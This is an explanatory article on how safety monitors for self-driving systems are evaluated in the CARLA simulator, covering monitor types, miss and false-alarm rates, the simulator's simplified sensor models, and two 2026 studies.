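# Testing Autonomous-Driving Safety Monitors in the CARLA Simulator: What the Results Show and How Real Sensor Degradation Changes Them

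## What is a safety monitor, and why is it tested in simulation?

A safety monitor is a component that runs beside a self-driving system, estimates whether that system is failing or about to fail, and triggers a warning or a fallback. The self-driving system is the software and hardware that perceive the road, plan a path and control the car. In a fallback, the driver takes over, a simpler controller steps in, or the car comes to a safe stop. Much of the published evidence on how well monitors work comes from driving simulators such as CARLA, an open-source program that generates streets, traffic and sensor data.

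Engineers want a safety monitor because modern driving systems use neural networks to perceive the road. A network learns from examples, so nobody can specify exactly where it works. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a network can also give a wrong answer with high confidence, so its own confidence score can't serve as the alarm.

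*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a full chain from sensor to fallback, with two monitors that have been tried on a real vehicle. Cameras, radar and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses) send their data to several neural networks at once, and each network lists objects with their class, position and orientation. The car fuses the lists into one picture, a planner picks a path, and a controller sets steering, throttle and brake. The Function Monitor compares the object lists and excludes a network whose list deviates too far from the others. The Anomaly Monitor searches the scene for objects unlike those in the training data. If it finds one, it switches the car to a simpler perception path, which groups laser points into clusters and classifies them by fixed rules of size and shape, with rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.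 If that is not enough, the car makes an emergency stop or a remote operator intervenes.

A monitor can take its input from raw sensor data, from the internal activity of a network, or from outputs such as object lists and planned paths. If it uses the same camera as the driving system, dirt on the lens affects the images both receive.

### Four kinds of monitor

The simplest monitors are rule checks on distance and speed. A common one, time-to-collision, divides the gap to the car ahead by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 20-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second leaves two seconds, which is too short if the rule's minimum is, say, three. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a more elaborate set of formulas for safe distances. Rules are fast and anyone can inspect them, but they need trustworthy inputs. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that compares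 its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. On a city street that rule would stop the car for everything, so the car needs a neural network to distinguish pedestrians from moving vehicles. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the rule uses the distance to the next object behind him, which appears safe.

A detector of unfamiliar input compares current sensor data with the data from training. A historical example is SelfOracle, which *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) presented as a way to predict crashes and departures from the road. Its core is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. The researchers trained it only on images from normal driving, so it rebuilds a sunny road well but a snowy night badly. The risk score is the mean squared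 difference between the pixels of the original and the copy, and a running average keeps a single odd frame from setting off an alarm.

The alarm threshold is the value of the risk score above which the monitor raises an alarm. To choose it, Stocco and Calzana fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the scores from normal driving and computed

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε),

where θ is the threshold, F the cumulative form of the fitted curve and ε the rate of false alarms they would accept in normal conditions. In their worked example the curve has shape 15 and rate 392. The average score is then about 0.038, and the threshold lies near 0.056 for ε = 5% and near 0.065 for ε = 1%. SelfOracle's purpose is to predict failures, but no failure went into its training. It belongs with the detectors of unfamiliar input.

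Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), whose application is runway detection for landing aircraft, stress in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that an input's unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error. A network may handle snow that was absent from its training data and still fail on an ordinary bend in sunshine.

Uncertainty estimates address this by measuring how unsure the driving model is of its own output. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) trained several copies of one steering network from different random starting weights and ran all of them on each camera image. The monitor raises an alarm when the variance in their steering angles is high. (The study also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with a random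 selection of its neurons switched off on each pass.) Five copies caught 94% of failures, averaged over windows of one to three seconds before the car left the track, and SelfOracle caught 79%. The difference was larger in sunny weather with driving models that the benchmark's creators had deliberately made faulty, where the copies caught 92% and SelfOracle caught 57%. The images in those drives looked normal, so a detector of unfamiliar images had little to detect. However, Grewal and colleagues trained new copies, kept only those that drove well, and applied them to drives from an existing dataset, so the disagreement they measured was not strictly the uncertainty of the faulty model that had left the road.

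Some safety monitors learn from past failures to predict new ones. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a camera-based driving model on real driving data and recorded where its manoeuvres departed from the human driver's. They then trained a predictor of these departures to warn the driver early of difficult scenes. A current example is *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026), a monitor built for Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. It uses messages from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules to estimate the risk of a collision within the next three seconds. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) uses past failures more loosely, by putting descriptions of known failure types in the prompt of a vision-language model, which processes images and text together.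 An alarm hands control to a simple geometric planner.

### Alarms, misses and lead time

SelfOracle's published counts show how to evaluate a monitor. The researchers recorded 72 simulated drives, in which three driving systems each drove three tracks in normal conditions and in rain, snow, fog and changing daylight. They split the recordings into windows of about three seconds and checked whether the monitor's score crossed the threshold in each one. The table gives the results of one version of the autoencoder for the drives with altered weather or light.

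| | Threshold set for ε = 5% | Threshold set for ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with an alarm in time | 405 | 294 |
| Failures without an alarm in time | 121 | 232 |
| Safe windows with an alarm | 1,027 | 619 |
| Safe windows without an alarm | 7,622 | 11,208 |
| Miss rate | 23% | 44% |
| False-alarm rate | 12% | 5% |

The miss rate is the share of failures that the monitor doesn't flag in time, here 121 of 526 with the lower threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe time windows in which the monitor raises an alarm, here 1,027 of 8,649. (The number of safe windows differs between the columns because the researchers left out consecutive repeats of a false alarm.) Raising the threshold cuts the false-alarm rate by more than half but nearly doubles the miss rate. Lowering both rates requires a better score, because changing the threshold lowers one only by raising the other.

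The false-alarm rates in the table exceed ε because the researchers set the threshold using normal driving. In normal conditions, the false-alarm rate was close to its target, at 4.6% for the 5% setting and 0.2% for the 1% setting. Moderate rain raised the score even where the car stayed on the road. The paper's introduction gives SelfOracle's best-known result as 77% of failures predicted with a 1% false-alarm rate, but the results table lists the 77% under the 5% setting. At the 1% setting, the monitor predicted 56%. When safe windows far outnumber failures, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. With the lower threshold, fewer than three alarms in ten preceded a failure.

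Lead time is the time between the alarm and the last moment when the failure can still be prevented. Stocco and Calzana allowed a margin for this by counting an alarm only if it came in a window that closed 50 frames, a little over four seconds, before the crash or departure from the road. Other studies measure up to the impact itself, which makes monitors look better. At simulated intersections, EvoEye warned a median of 2.8 seconds before the collision, and a time-to-collision rule only 1.1 seconds. If the car needs two seconds of braking to avoid the crash, EvoEye's median warning leaves 0.8 seconds of lead time and the rule's alarm comes too late.

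A monitor's score also depends on what is counted. Cheng and colleagues scored whole scenarios as well, counting any alarm before a crash as a detection. By that measure, the RSS rule detected 3 of 25 crashes in a highway scenario, although all its alarms came when no collision was near.

### CARLA and closed-loop testing

Training a monitor to learn from failures requires examples of them, as does estimating a monitor's miss rate. Collecting hundreds of crashes on public roads would be irresponsible, but Cheng and colleagues were able to do so in simulation. They recorded 67 crashes in a highway cut-in scenario and 271 at an unprotected intersection, simulating each scenario for twelve hours.

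Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) released CARLA, short for Car Learning to Act, as an open simulator for urban driving. It is built on Unreal Engine 4, a commercial game engine. A server runs the simulated world and renders the scene, while a client connects the driving system to the server, sending steering, throttle and brake commands and receiving sensor readings. The client can also reset the scene, change the weather or traffic density, and move or replace sensors. The first version had two small towns, 18 combinations of light and weather, and cameras as its only ordinary sensors. CARLA has since gained a wider range of sensors, whose readings come from simplified formulas, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also lists a safety module based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage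 Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), companies use CARLA for virtual tests of production systems, and research groups use it as a common standard for comparison.

The exchange between client and server makes closed-loop testing possible, meaning that the car's actions change what its sensors receive next. If the driving system steers left, the next image shows the road from further left, and a small error can grow over several seconds into a departure from the lane. In a recording of a real drive, the next image is the same whatever the driving system decides. The monitor should also be tested in a closed loop, because an alarm that triggers braking changes the rest of the drive. In SelfOracle's evaluation, the driving systems controlled the steering in the simulator, but the researchers scored the alarms afterwards on recordings, so no alarm affected a drive.

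Simulation also supplies ground truth, the exact state of the simulated world, which a real car has to estimate. CARLA provides the position and outline of every moving object and records collisions, so a script can mark the exact frame of every failure without anyone watching video. Stocco and Calzana chose a simulator (Udacity's, not CARLA) partly because the public recordings of real driving they might have used contained no crashes.

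Ground truth is used to score the monitor and must not be part of its input. Cheng and colleagues follow this rule. They also run Apollo on simulated sensor data, whereas some earlier tests gave it the true positions of all objects. Using true positions removes perception errors, which are among the problems a monitor is meant to catch.

Simulation is also safer and cheaper than road testing. Every driving system must handle a child running into the road, but a test with a real child would be too dangerous. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) report that a single simulation can take up to several minutes, but they completed 34,416 of them in CARLA. They could also replay risky moments with small changes, for instance with a faster car in place of one that had narrowly avoided a collision. Developers can repeat the whole set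 of simulations after each software update, while road testing alone would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show statistically that a system is as safe as a human driver.

### The reality gap

How far such results carry over to a real car depends on the reality gap, the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real situation. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, find this gap in many places, including the look of the images, the behaviour of other road users, the vehicle's response to its controls, and the timing of its computers. One experiment can mix real and simulated parts, as when a physical control unit from a car processes simulated camera images, so a test may be realistic in some respects but not others.

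A simulator that is milder than the real world produces false confidence, because failures that would occur on the road do not occur in the test. This can happen in two ways when testing a safety monitor. The driving system may drive better in simulation than on the road, which hides failures that the monitor ought to face, and the monitor may receive cleaner data than a real camera delivers, which makes the remaining failures easier to recognise. A threshold that separates safe from unsafe driving well on clean images may separate them poorly when low sun shines into the lens.

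A simulator can also produce failures that don't occur in the real world. For example, a badly drawn shadow on the road may look like an obstacle to the perception network, causing the car to brake. Lambertenghi and colleagues call these failures false alarms, which are different from a monitor's false alarms. Engineers lose time on them until someone tries to reproduce the failure with a real car and cannot. False confidence is harder to discover because nobody has a reason to repeat a test on a track when it showed no failures in simulation.

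## What do CARLA's sensors model, and what do they leave out?

CARLA's sensor data are cleaner than a real car's, but how much cleaner depends on the formula behind each sensor and the settings the tester chooses. CARLA's *Sensors reference*, the official documentation for the 0.9 versions, lists these settings and their defaults. Those versions run on Unreal Engine 4. Since December 2024, the project has also released versions that run on Unreal Engine 5. The source code of these newer versions shows how the LiDAR and radar compute each reading.

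### Camera

The game engine produces the image for CARLA's ordinary camera by calculating the colour of each pixel from the shapes, surfaces and lights of the virtual street. It then adds effects that imitate a lens and an image sensor. It darkens the edges of the image, adds grain, lets bright lights spill into their surroundings, blurs objects far from the focal distance and adjusts the exposure to the light. It also draws lens flare, the reflections that a bright light causes inside a lens. A single setting, 0.1 by default, controls the strength of the flare, and the documentation does not relate it to any real lens.

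All these effects are on by default. The grain has no strength setting of its own, so a tester who needs the noise of a particular camera at night has to add it to the finished images. Two more effects are set to zero by default: colour fringes, which are strongest near the edges of the image, and a blur that grows with distance to imitate scattering in the air.

Automatic exposure is one of the few camera effects that vary over time. By default it adapts three times as fast to a brighter scene as to a darker one, so the image stays too dark for a while after the car enters a tunnel. The default exposure compensation is 0.75 stops on Linux and zero on Windows, which makes the Linux exposure about 1.7 times as bright. An alarm threshold that suits SelfOracle's pixel-based score on one system may therefore be wrong on the other.

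CARLA's camera settings don't include mud, ice or scratches on the lens. They also leave out rolling shutter. Many real cameras read out an image row by row, so a lamp post that passes quickly appears to lean. CARLA renders all rows from a single state of the world, so the post stays upright.

Several of CARLA's other cameras have no counterpart on a real car. The depth camera gives the true distance to the surface in each pixel, with millimetre precision, and the segmentation camera labels each pixel with the class of the object it belongs to. Both outputs are ground truth, so a driving system that uses them skips most of the work of perception.

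### LiDAR

The simulated LiDAR uses ray casting. For each laser and direction, the program follows a straight line from the sensor to the first surface it hits and records that point. The default sensor has 32 lasers, turns ten times a second and sends out 56,000 rays a second, so each laser covers 175 directions per turn, about two degrees apart. At 50 metres, neighbouring rays are 1.8 metres apart, and a pedestrian could stand between them. The default range is only 10 metres, so a tester has to raise it before the sensor is useful in traffic.

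Each point also has an intensity, which stands for the strength of the returning light:

I/I₀ = e^(−a·d)

I₀ is the original strength, d is the distance to the surface in metres, and a is the attenuation, the rate at which the air weakens the light. With the default a of 0.004 per metre, the intensity is e^(−0.2), or about 82% of I₀, at 50 metres and about 67% at 100 metres. CARLA's *RayCastLidar.cpp*, the source file for this sensor in the Unreal Engine 5 versions, uses no other term to calculate intensity. A black car and a white road sign at the same distance therefore have the same intensity, regardless of the angle at which the ray hits them.

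CARLA then removes some of the points, in two steps. The general drop-off discards a fixed share of the rays at random before the program traces them, by default 45%. A second drop-off depends on the intensity. Above a limit of 0.8, every point stays. Below it, the probability p of losing a point rises in a straight line from zero at the limit to 0.4 at zero intensity:

p = 0.4 × (1 − (I/I₀)/0.8)

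With the default attenuation, the intensity falls to the limit of 0.8 at about 56 metres. Only the general drop-off applies to points closer than that, so about 55 of every 100 rays aimed at a surface return a point. At 100 metres, p is 6.5% and about 51 of every 100 rays return a point.

A tester might try to imitate fog by raising the attenuation. The table shows the result for a surface at 50 metres with the default drop-off settings.

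| Attenuation a (per metre) | Intensity | Points lost to weak intensity | Rays that return a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 (default) | 82% | 0% | 55% |
| 0.02 | 37% | 22% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 40% | 33% |

A third of the rays still return a point however thick the simulated air is, because the second drop-off never removes more than 40%. Every surviving point also has the correct distance. To make distant objects disappear, the tester must also raise the loss at zero intensity. When this loss is raised from 0.4 to 1, fewer than 1% of the rays in the last row return a point.

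The lidar's distance noise is zero by default. CARLA's *LidarDescription.h*, which holds the defaults for the newer versions, has the same noise, attenuation and drop-off values. When a tester turns the noise on, CARLA shifts each point along its ray by a random amount from a normal distribution. The amount does not depend on the distance or the surface, and the angle of the ray remains exact.

A real laser beam has width, so it can hit both the edge of a pedestrian and the wall behind him, and many devices report both echoes. CARLA's rays have no width and produce at most one point each. The model also leaves out backscatter, the light that fog droplets reflect back to the sensor, which can appear as an object where there is none. CARLA's code can remove or move points but not add false ones, so this LiDAR can test a monitor on sparse data but not on false obstacles caused by fog.

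A real LiDAR also takes time to rotate. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres during a 0.1-second rotation, which distorts the scan. In CARLA, all points from one simulation step show the scene at the same instant. A tester can reproduce part of the distortion by running the simulation at 100 steps a second, so that each step covers a tenth of the rotation and traffic moves between steps.

### Radar

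CARLA's radar, implemented in *Radar.cpp*, also traces straight lines to the first surface they hit. By default it sends 1,500 rays a second in random directions within a cone 30 degrees wide and 100 metres long. At 20 simulation steps a second, that is 75 rays per step.

A real radar derives speed from the frequency shift of the echo. CARLA looks up the true velocity of the object the ray hits, subtracts the radar's velocity, and keeps the component along the ray. If the car is driving at 20 m/s behind another car going 10 m/s, a ray pointing straight ahead gives a closing speed of exactly 10 m/s.

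CARLA's radar has no noise setting, and its readings do not include the strength of the echo. The code turns off the engine's option to report surface material, so a steel lorry and a pedestrian are equally easy to detect. Each ray ends at the first surface it hits, so the radar does not model multipath, in which an echo bounces off a guard rail or the road and makes an object appear in the wrong place. It also does not model interference from other cars' radars.

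CARLA's radar is close to ground truth, apart from the gaps between its rays. This matters most for monitors that use the radar to check the camera, because they will detect camera errors more easily in CARLA than in a real car.

### Satellite positioning and inertial sensor

CARLA simulates satellite positioning by converting the car's true map position to latitude, longitude and altitude. The tester can add a constant offset and random noise to each coordinate, but both are zero by default. With these defaults, a driving system that follows a stored route can keep its lane by position alone, however badly it detects the lane markings. The settings can imitate a receiver that is slightly wrong everywhere, but not an error that appears between tall buildings and disappears on the next open road.

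The inertial sensor measures acceleration, rotation and compass direction, which CARLA reads from the vehicle's current state. Users can add random noise to acceleration, and both random noise and a constant offset to rotation, but these settings again default to zero. CARLA has no setting for a constant offset in acceleration or for any error in the compass.

| Sensor | On by default | Zero unless the tester changes it | No setting |
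|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Grain, light spill, flare, automatic exposure | Colour fringes, blur with distance | Lens dirt, rolling shutter |
| LiDAR | Random loss of points, extra loss at low intensity | Distance noise | Second echoes, backscatter, surface reflectivity |
| Radar | None | None | Noise, multipath, interference |
| Satellite positioning | None | Offset and scatter in all three coordinates | Errors that depend on the surroundings |
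| Inertial sensor | None | Scatter in acceleration, offset and scatter in rotation | Constant acceleration error, compass error |

CARLA does not model timing faults for any sensor. Each reading comes with a frame number, a timestamp from the simulator's single clock and the sensor's exact position at that moment. The tester can choose how often a sensor delivers data, but CARLA has no setting for late, irregular or lost readings. When a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, a camera image that arrives a tenth of a second late shows the view from two metres back. To test a monitor against late data, the tester has to delay the data in the receiving program. Some versions of CARLA also had unintended timing errors. The changelog for the Unreal Engine 5 versions includes a fix to the consistency of camera frames and their timestamps.

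### Which sensors the weather affects

A tester can set the clouds, rain, fog and position of the sun. These settings change the camera images but do not affect the LiDAR, radar, satellite positioning or inertial sensor. In CARLA's code, every entry in the weather module's list of rain effects belongs to a camera. The LiDAR's attenuation is set separately on the sensor and stays at 0.004 even in the thickest fog. The radar code has no weather term.

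Suppose a monitor compares the objects detected by camera, LiDAR and radar, and flags a sensor as faulty when it disagrees with the other two. CARLA's fog degrades only the camera, so the monitor flags the correct sensor every time. Real fog also degrades the LiDAR, so the camera and LiDAR may both miss a pedestrian that the radar detects, and the monitor would then flag the radar. Unless the tester manually degrades the LiDAR data to match, the monitor would pass a test in simulated fog even though it may fail in real fog.

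Rain in CARLA does not make the roads slippery, so a tester who wants longer braking distances has to lower the friction separately. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) varies both weather and friction as parameters of its CARLA scenarios. Friction affects how early a safety monitor must raise an alarm, because an alarm that is early enough on a dry road may come too late on a wet one.

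### The autopilot drives on ground truth

CARLA can also drive a car itself, without using a camera or LiDAR. One command hands the car to the Traffic Manager, which CARLA's introduction describes as a built-in system for controlling the vehicles other than the one under study. The Traffic Manager gets the positions of other road users, the state of the traffic lights and the course of the road directly from the simulator. According to the changelog, it steers by the angle to a target point on the road map. When a long vehicle needs to swing wide at a junction, the Traffic Manager first checks whether the space beside the vehicle is occupied.

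A test that uses the autopilot as the driving system therefore does not test perception. If the tester covered every camera, the car would drive the same way. The autopilot can still crash, for instance when another car cuts in too closely, but never because it failed to detect something. A monitor that checks the camera images could raise an alarm in fog, and the test would count the alarm as false because the car drove on safely. With a driving system that relied on those images, the same alarm might have preceded a crash. The monitor's miss and false-alarm rates from the autopilot test would not apply to that system.

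Monitor researchers can use the autopilot to supply surrounding traffic and to record hours of normal driving as training images for a detector of unfamiliar input. It is also adequate for testing a rule about distance and speed in isolation, as long as the result is understood as the rule's performance with perfect inputs.

Scripted tests raise the same issue. Chandra Shekar and Arab had a language model write CARLA programs from descriptions of hazards. Their sample program for a pedestrian crossing places a pedestrian, starts him walking at 1.5 metres per second and sets the car's speed to 35 km/h by command. One of their scenarios, in which a child runs out between parked vehicles, is meant to test the limits of perception, but it can do so only if the driving system gets its information about the child from a sensor. They ran more than 1,000 scenarios and report complete coverage of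 five parameters: the speed of the car, the speed of the pedestrian or cyclist, the angle of approach, the starting distance and the time of appearance. Sensor quality is not one of them, so a study can reach full coverage by this measure even if every scenario uses perfect sensors.

CARLA's optional RSS module, which the documentation lists as a sensor, also works from ground truth. It applies the RSS formulas to the simulator's own record of the surrounding vehicles and can limit the car's acceleration accordingly. Comparing this module with a monitor that has only camera images gives the module an advantage it would not have on a road.

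### What the Unreal Engine 5 releases changed

Version 0.10.0, the first on the new engine, mainly improved the camera image. *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) credits two parts of the engine: Nanite, which allows far more detailed shapes, and Lumen, which computes how light bounces between surfaces. The one town rebuilt for this version has potholes and speed bumps, which affect the vehicle's motion and its sensors as well as the look of the road.

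The same release notes list what the version lacked. The weather was fixed at a daylight setting, and testers could not change the clouds, rain, fog or sun. They therefore could not test the more realistic reflections under a low sun. Of the towns in earlier versions, only the rebuilt one was included. The engine also left out motion blur in images below 1080p, and the default size in the 0.9 documentation is only 800 by 600 pixels. A stock installation of 0.10.0 was therefore less suitable than its predecessors for testing a monitor in bad weather, although its images looked better.

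Later versions have closed some of these gaps. CARLA's documentation for version 1.0, which runs on Unreal Engine 5.8, again lists weather as something testers can control. The changelog also lists a new solid-state LiDAR modelled on the commercial Hesai AT128. It has 128 lasers and a narrower field of view, but it reuses the older sensor's formulas for intensity, drop-off and noise. The new engine has made the camera more realistic, but the LiDAR still models fog as a loss of points.

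CARLA's Unreal Engine 4 line also gained support for images generated by neural networks. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) presents Cosmos Transfer1, an NVIDIA model that restyles CARLA's output according to a text prompt, for example with different weather or lighting. CARLA's *AI Rendering* describes a second NVIDIA tool, NuRec, which builds a three-dimensional scene from real camera or LiDAR recordings and lets the tester change the car's path or the sensor arrangement within it. Both tools can make the images look more like real ones. However, a prompt for fog does not set the visibility in metres, so testers still need a measured level of fog to find the visibility at which a monitor starts to miss failures.

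Because of these differences, a result from CARLA is hard to interpret without the version number and sensor settings. According to its list of releases, CARLA added its first radar and inertial sensor in version 0.9.7, in December 2019. Version 0.9.10 brought an upgraded LiDAR (CARLA, 2020), and Chandra Shekar and Arab still used that version in their 2025 study.

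## What can an experiment in CARLA show about a monitor?

An experiment in CARLA can show how a monitor behaves in the scenes the researchers chose and whether its intervention changes the outcome, but not how often the monitor will fail on real roads. Two studies from 2026 illustrate what such experiments can and can't show. In one, EvoEye predicts collisions for the Apollo driving system but does not intervene. In the other, a safety layer brakes the car when a neural network has missed an obstacle.

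### EvoEye: predicting a collision

EvoEye receives messages from Apollo's four modules 20 times a second. The messages contain the states of the detected obstacles, their expected paths, the car's own intended path and the driving commands. Small neural networks condense each message into a list of numbers and combine the four lists. They then turn the last five frames (a quarter of a second) into a risk score between 0 and 1. The calculation takes 2.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, well within a control cycle of 50 to 100 milliseconds.

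For training, Cheng and colleagues labelled every frame in the three seconds before a collision as unsafe and all others as safe. They chose three seconds because earlier work treats the last 0.5 to 3 seconds before impact as the time when preventive action is effective.

In the highway scenario, six other vehicles overtake, cut in and brake suddenly, and 20 parameters set their positions, speeds and timing. At the intersection, five vehicles turn across the car's path, cross it or merge, and 10 parameters set their speeds and start times. No parameter in either scenario describes weather or sensor quality. The researchers drew the parameter values at random, trained the monitor on the first six hours of runs, and used part of the next six to set its thresholds. They tested it on the remaining 75 highway runs, which had 25 crashes, and 132 intersection runs, which had 99.

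EvoEye's novelty is that it uses the monitor's errors to choose which scenarios to simulate next. For each past run, the program averages the difference between the monitor's risk score and the correct label, which is 1 for unsafe frames and 0 for safe ones. It then picks a past run at random and checks the errors of runs with similar parameters. If those errors are large or vary widely, the next scenario will probably have similar parameters too. Otherwise the program draws one from the whole parameter range. After every 20 new runs it retrains the monitor and recalculates all the errors, and it continues for six hours.

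The table compares EvoEye with time-to-collision, RSS and an autoencoder modelled on SelfOracle but given Apollo's messages instead of images. All thresholds were set to target a false-alarm rate of 5%. The last column is calculated from the study's frame counts and the share of alarms that were correct.

| Monitor | Highway: unsafe frames caught | Intersection: unsafe frames caught | Intersection: safe frames with an alarm |
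|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 0% | 35% | 6% |
| RSS | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Autoencoder | 11% | 23% | 9% |
| EvoEye before evolution | 49% | 65% | 5% |
| EvoEye after evolution | 56% | 75% | 6% |

By comparison, adding six hours of randomly chosen runs changed EvoEye's figures to 43% on the highway and 70% at the intersection. Searching for scenarios that cause crashes gave 40% and 66%. Choosing scenarios by the monitor's errors was therefore more useful than adding random runs or searching for crashes, although false alarms also rose slightly at the intersection.

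The results for whole runs are less impressive. Before evolution, EvoEye raised an alarm in all 25 highway runs that ended in a crash, but also in about 42 of the 50 that did not. At the intersection, it raised an alarm in 98 of 99 crash runs and about 26 of 33 safe ones. Time-to-collision raised an alarm in every intersection run, so it detected every crash but did not distinguish crash runs from safe ones.

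EvoEye's median warning time on the highway, 4.2 seconds, also calls for caution because it is longer than the three-second window. At least half of these warnings therefore began on frames labeled safe in the study. Some may have been early signs of the crash, and others may have been false alarms that happened to precede one.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one driving system in two kinds of scenario and considered only collisions. They also note that simulation cannot fully reproduce real sensing and traffic. Because no alarm triggered a fallback, the study does not show whether the warnings came early enough to prevent a crash.

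### Synergistic Simplex: preventing a collision

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, test a monitor that intervenes. Their design extends the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable component that engineers can't verify with a simple one that they can. The learned layer here is TransFuser++, a neural network that turns camera and LiDAR data into driving commands. The safety layer finds obstacles by grouping LiDAR points geometrically. A proof guarantees that it detects an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

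y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the grouping method. The car will therefore detect the obstacle once it is within (y − b)/k, and this distance sets the highest speed at which it can still stop in time.

In an earlier version, Perception Simplex, the safety layer could only monitor the learned layer and stop the car. Synergistic Simplex lets the two layers exchange information. The learned layer sends the safety layer the lane boundaries. The safety layer then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores those further away. When the learned layer is about to violate a safety constraint, the safety layer sends it that constraint, such as the position of an obstacle, and requests a new plan. If the new plan also fails the check, the car brakes.

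Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer to use unverified information, because one error could then defeat both layers. Bansal and colleagues prove that lane boundaries are admissible if lane detection and obstacle detection do not feed into each other. When only obstacle detection fails, the safety layer still has correct lanes and stops the car. When both fail, the probability of a wrong driving decision is

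p = f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁).

Here f₁ is the probability that the lane error reaches the planner, f₂ is the probability that the obstacle error reaches it, and f₃ is the probability that the lane error corrupts the safety layer. With illustrative values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, p is 56%. It would be 20% with Perception Simplex, which does not use the lanes, and 92% with no safety layer. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but under their formula it can be large when both functions fail. Both functions use the same sensors, so a dirty lens could cause the two errors together. Bansal and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that all sensors work correctly.

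The CARLA experiments took place in clear daylight on a good road without traffic. To create a fault, the researchers recorded the learned layer's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in place, so the car drove as if the network had detected nothing. They ran each combination ten times.

| | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a crash | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
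|---|---|---|
| Learned layer alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex (lane information only) | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No car hit the obstacle beside the lane, so the lane information cut unnecessary stops without causing a crash. With the obstacle in the lane, no car completed a route under either safety layer, because each run ended once the car stopped.

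TransFuser++ can't accept outside constraints, so the researchers tested the link from the safety layer to the learned layer in a second simulator, nuPlan, where the car completed 29 of 39 routes. They have not yet tested both links in one driving system.

The study assumes working sensors, correct lane detection and stationary obstacles. Bansal and colleagues argue that the guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, and therefore on highways that separate the two directions of traffic. But a vehicle that cuts in, as in EvoEye's highway scenario, can appear within the stopping distance.

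### Which claims can such tests support?

| Claim | Can a CARLA test support it by itself? |
|---|---|
| The alarm logic and fallback work as designed | Yes |
| A given fault can cause a miss | Yes |
| One monitor beats another | Yes, under the conditions tested |
| An intervention prevented a simulated crash | Yes, if the scene runs with and without it |
| The monitor has a certain miss rate on real roads | No |
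| It raises a certain number of false alarms per real kilometre | No |
| A certain alarm threshold suits real sensors | No |

Alarm logic is software, so the same code can run in the simulator and in the car. A tester can create the conditions that should trigger each response and check that it occurs. Bansal and colleagues did this by placing obstacles in and beside the lane. The test must include the fallback, because a correct alarm may have no effect on the car. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which presents a monitor that can reject a driving model's planned path, points out that detecting a conflict is not enough if the system can overrule the correction. In its scenario with crossing animals, only one of the five set-ups avoided a collision.

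One example is enough to show that a fault can cause a miss. In a second encounter in *AutoAgent0*, an uncertainty-based monitor could intervene only after giving a warning in three consecutive updates. The warning did not last that long, and the car hit a pedestrian. The same rule would also prevent intervention on a real road if a warning lasted fewer than three updates. If an odd feature of the simulated image had caused the miss instead, only repeating the test physically could show whether the failure would happen outside the simulator.

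A test without misses proves much less than a test with one. Bansal and colleagues put faults only into the learned layer, so their results do not show which faults would make the safety layer fail. A tester could investigate that by removing LiDAR points from the obstacle until the safety layer no longer brakes.

CARLA is well suited to comparing monitors because each can be tested on the same runs. At the intersection, EvoEye caught nearly twice as many unsafe frames as time-to-collision and raised slightly fewer false alarms, so a more sensitive threshold can't explain its advantage. The ranking may change under other conditions. In fog, for example, a camera-based monitor could perform worse than a radar-based one.

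The definition of failure also affects the ranking. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines monitors that use the internal activity of a driving network. Under some definitions, a simpler monitor that did not use this activity did better. When failure meant a wrong heading, even the navigation command, such as an instruction to turn, predicted it with a score of 0.795, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because heading errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. A convincing comparison should therefore include a trivial alarm, such as one based only on the navigation command, as well as rival monitors.

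### Running the scene with and without the monitor

A simulator also lets the tester see what would have happened without the monitor's intervention, which a road test cannot do. The tester runs a scene with the monitor off, resets it, and runs it again with the monitor on. If only the first run ends in a crash and nothing else differed, the intervention prevented the crash. Bansal and colleagues' in-lane test makes this kind of comparison. All ten runs without a safety layer ended in a crash, and none did with the layer on.

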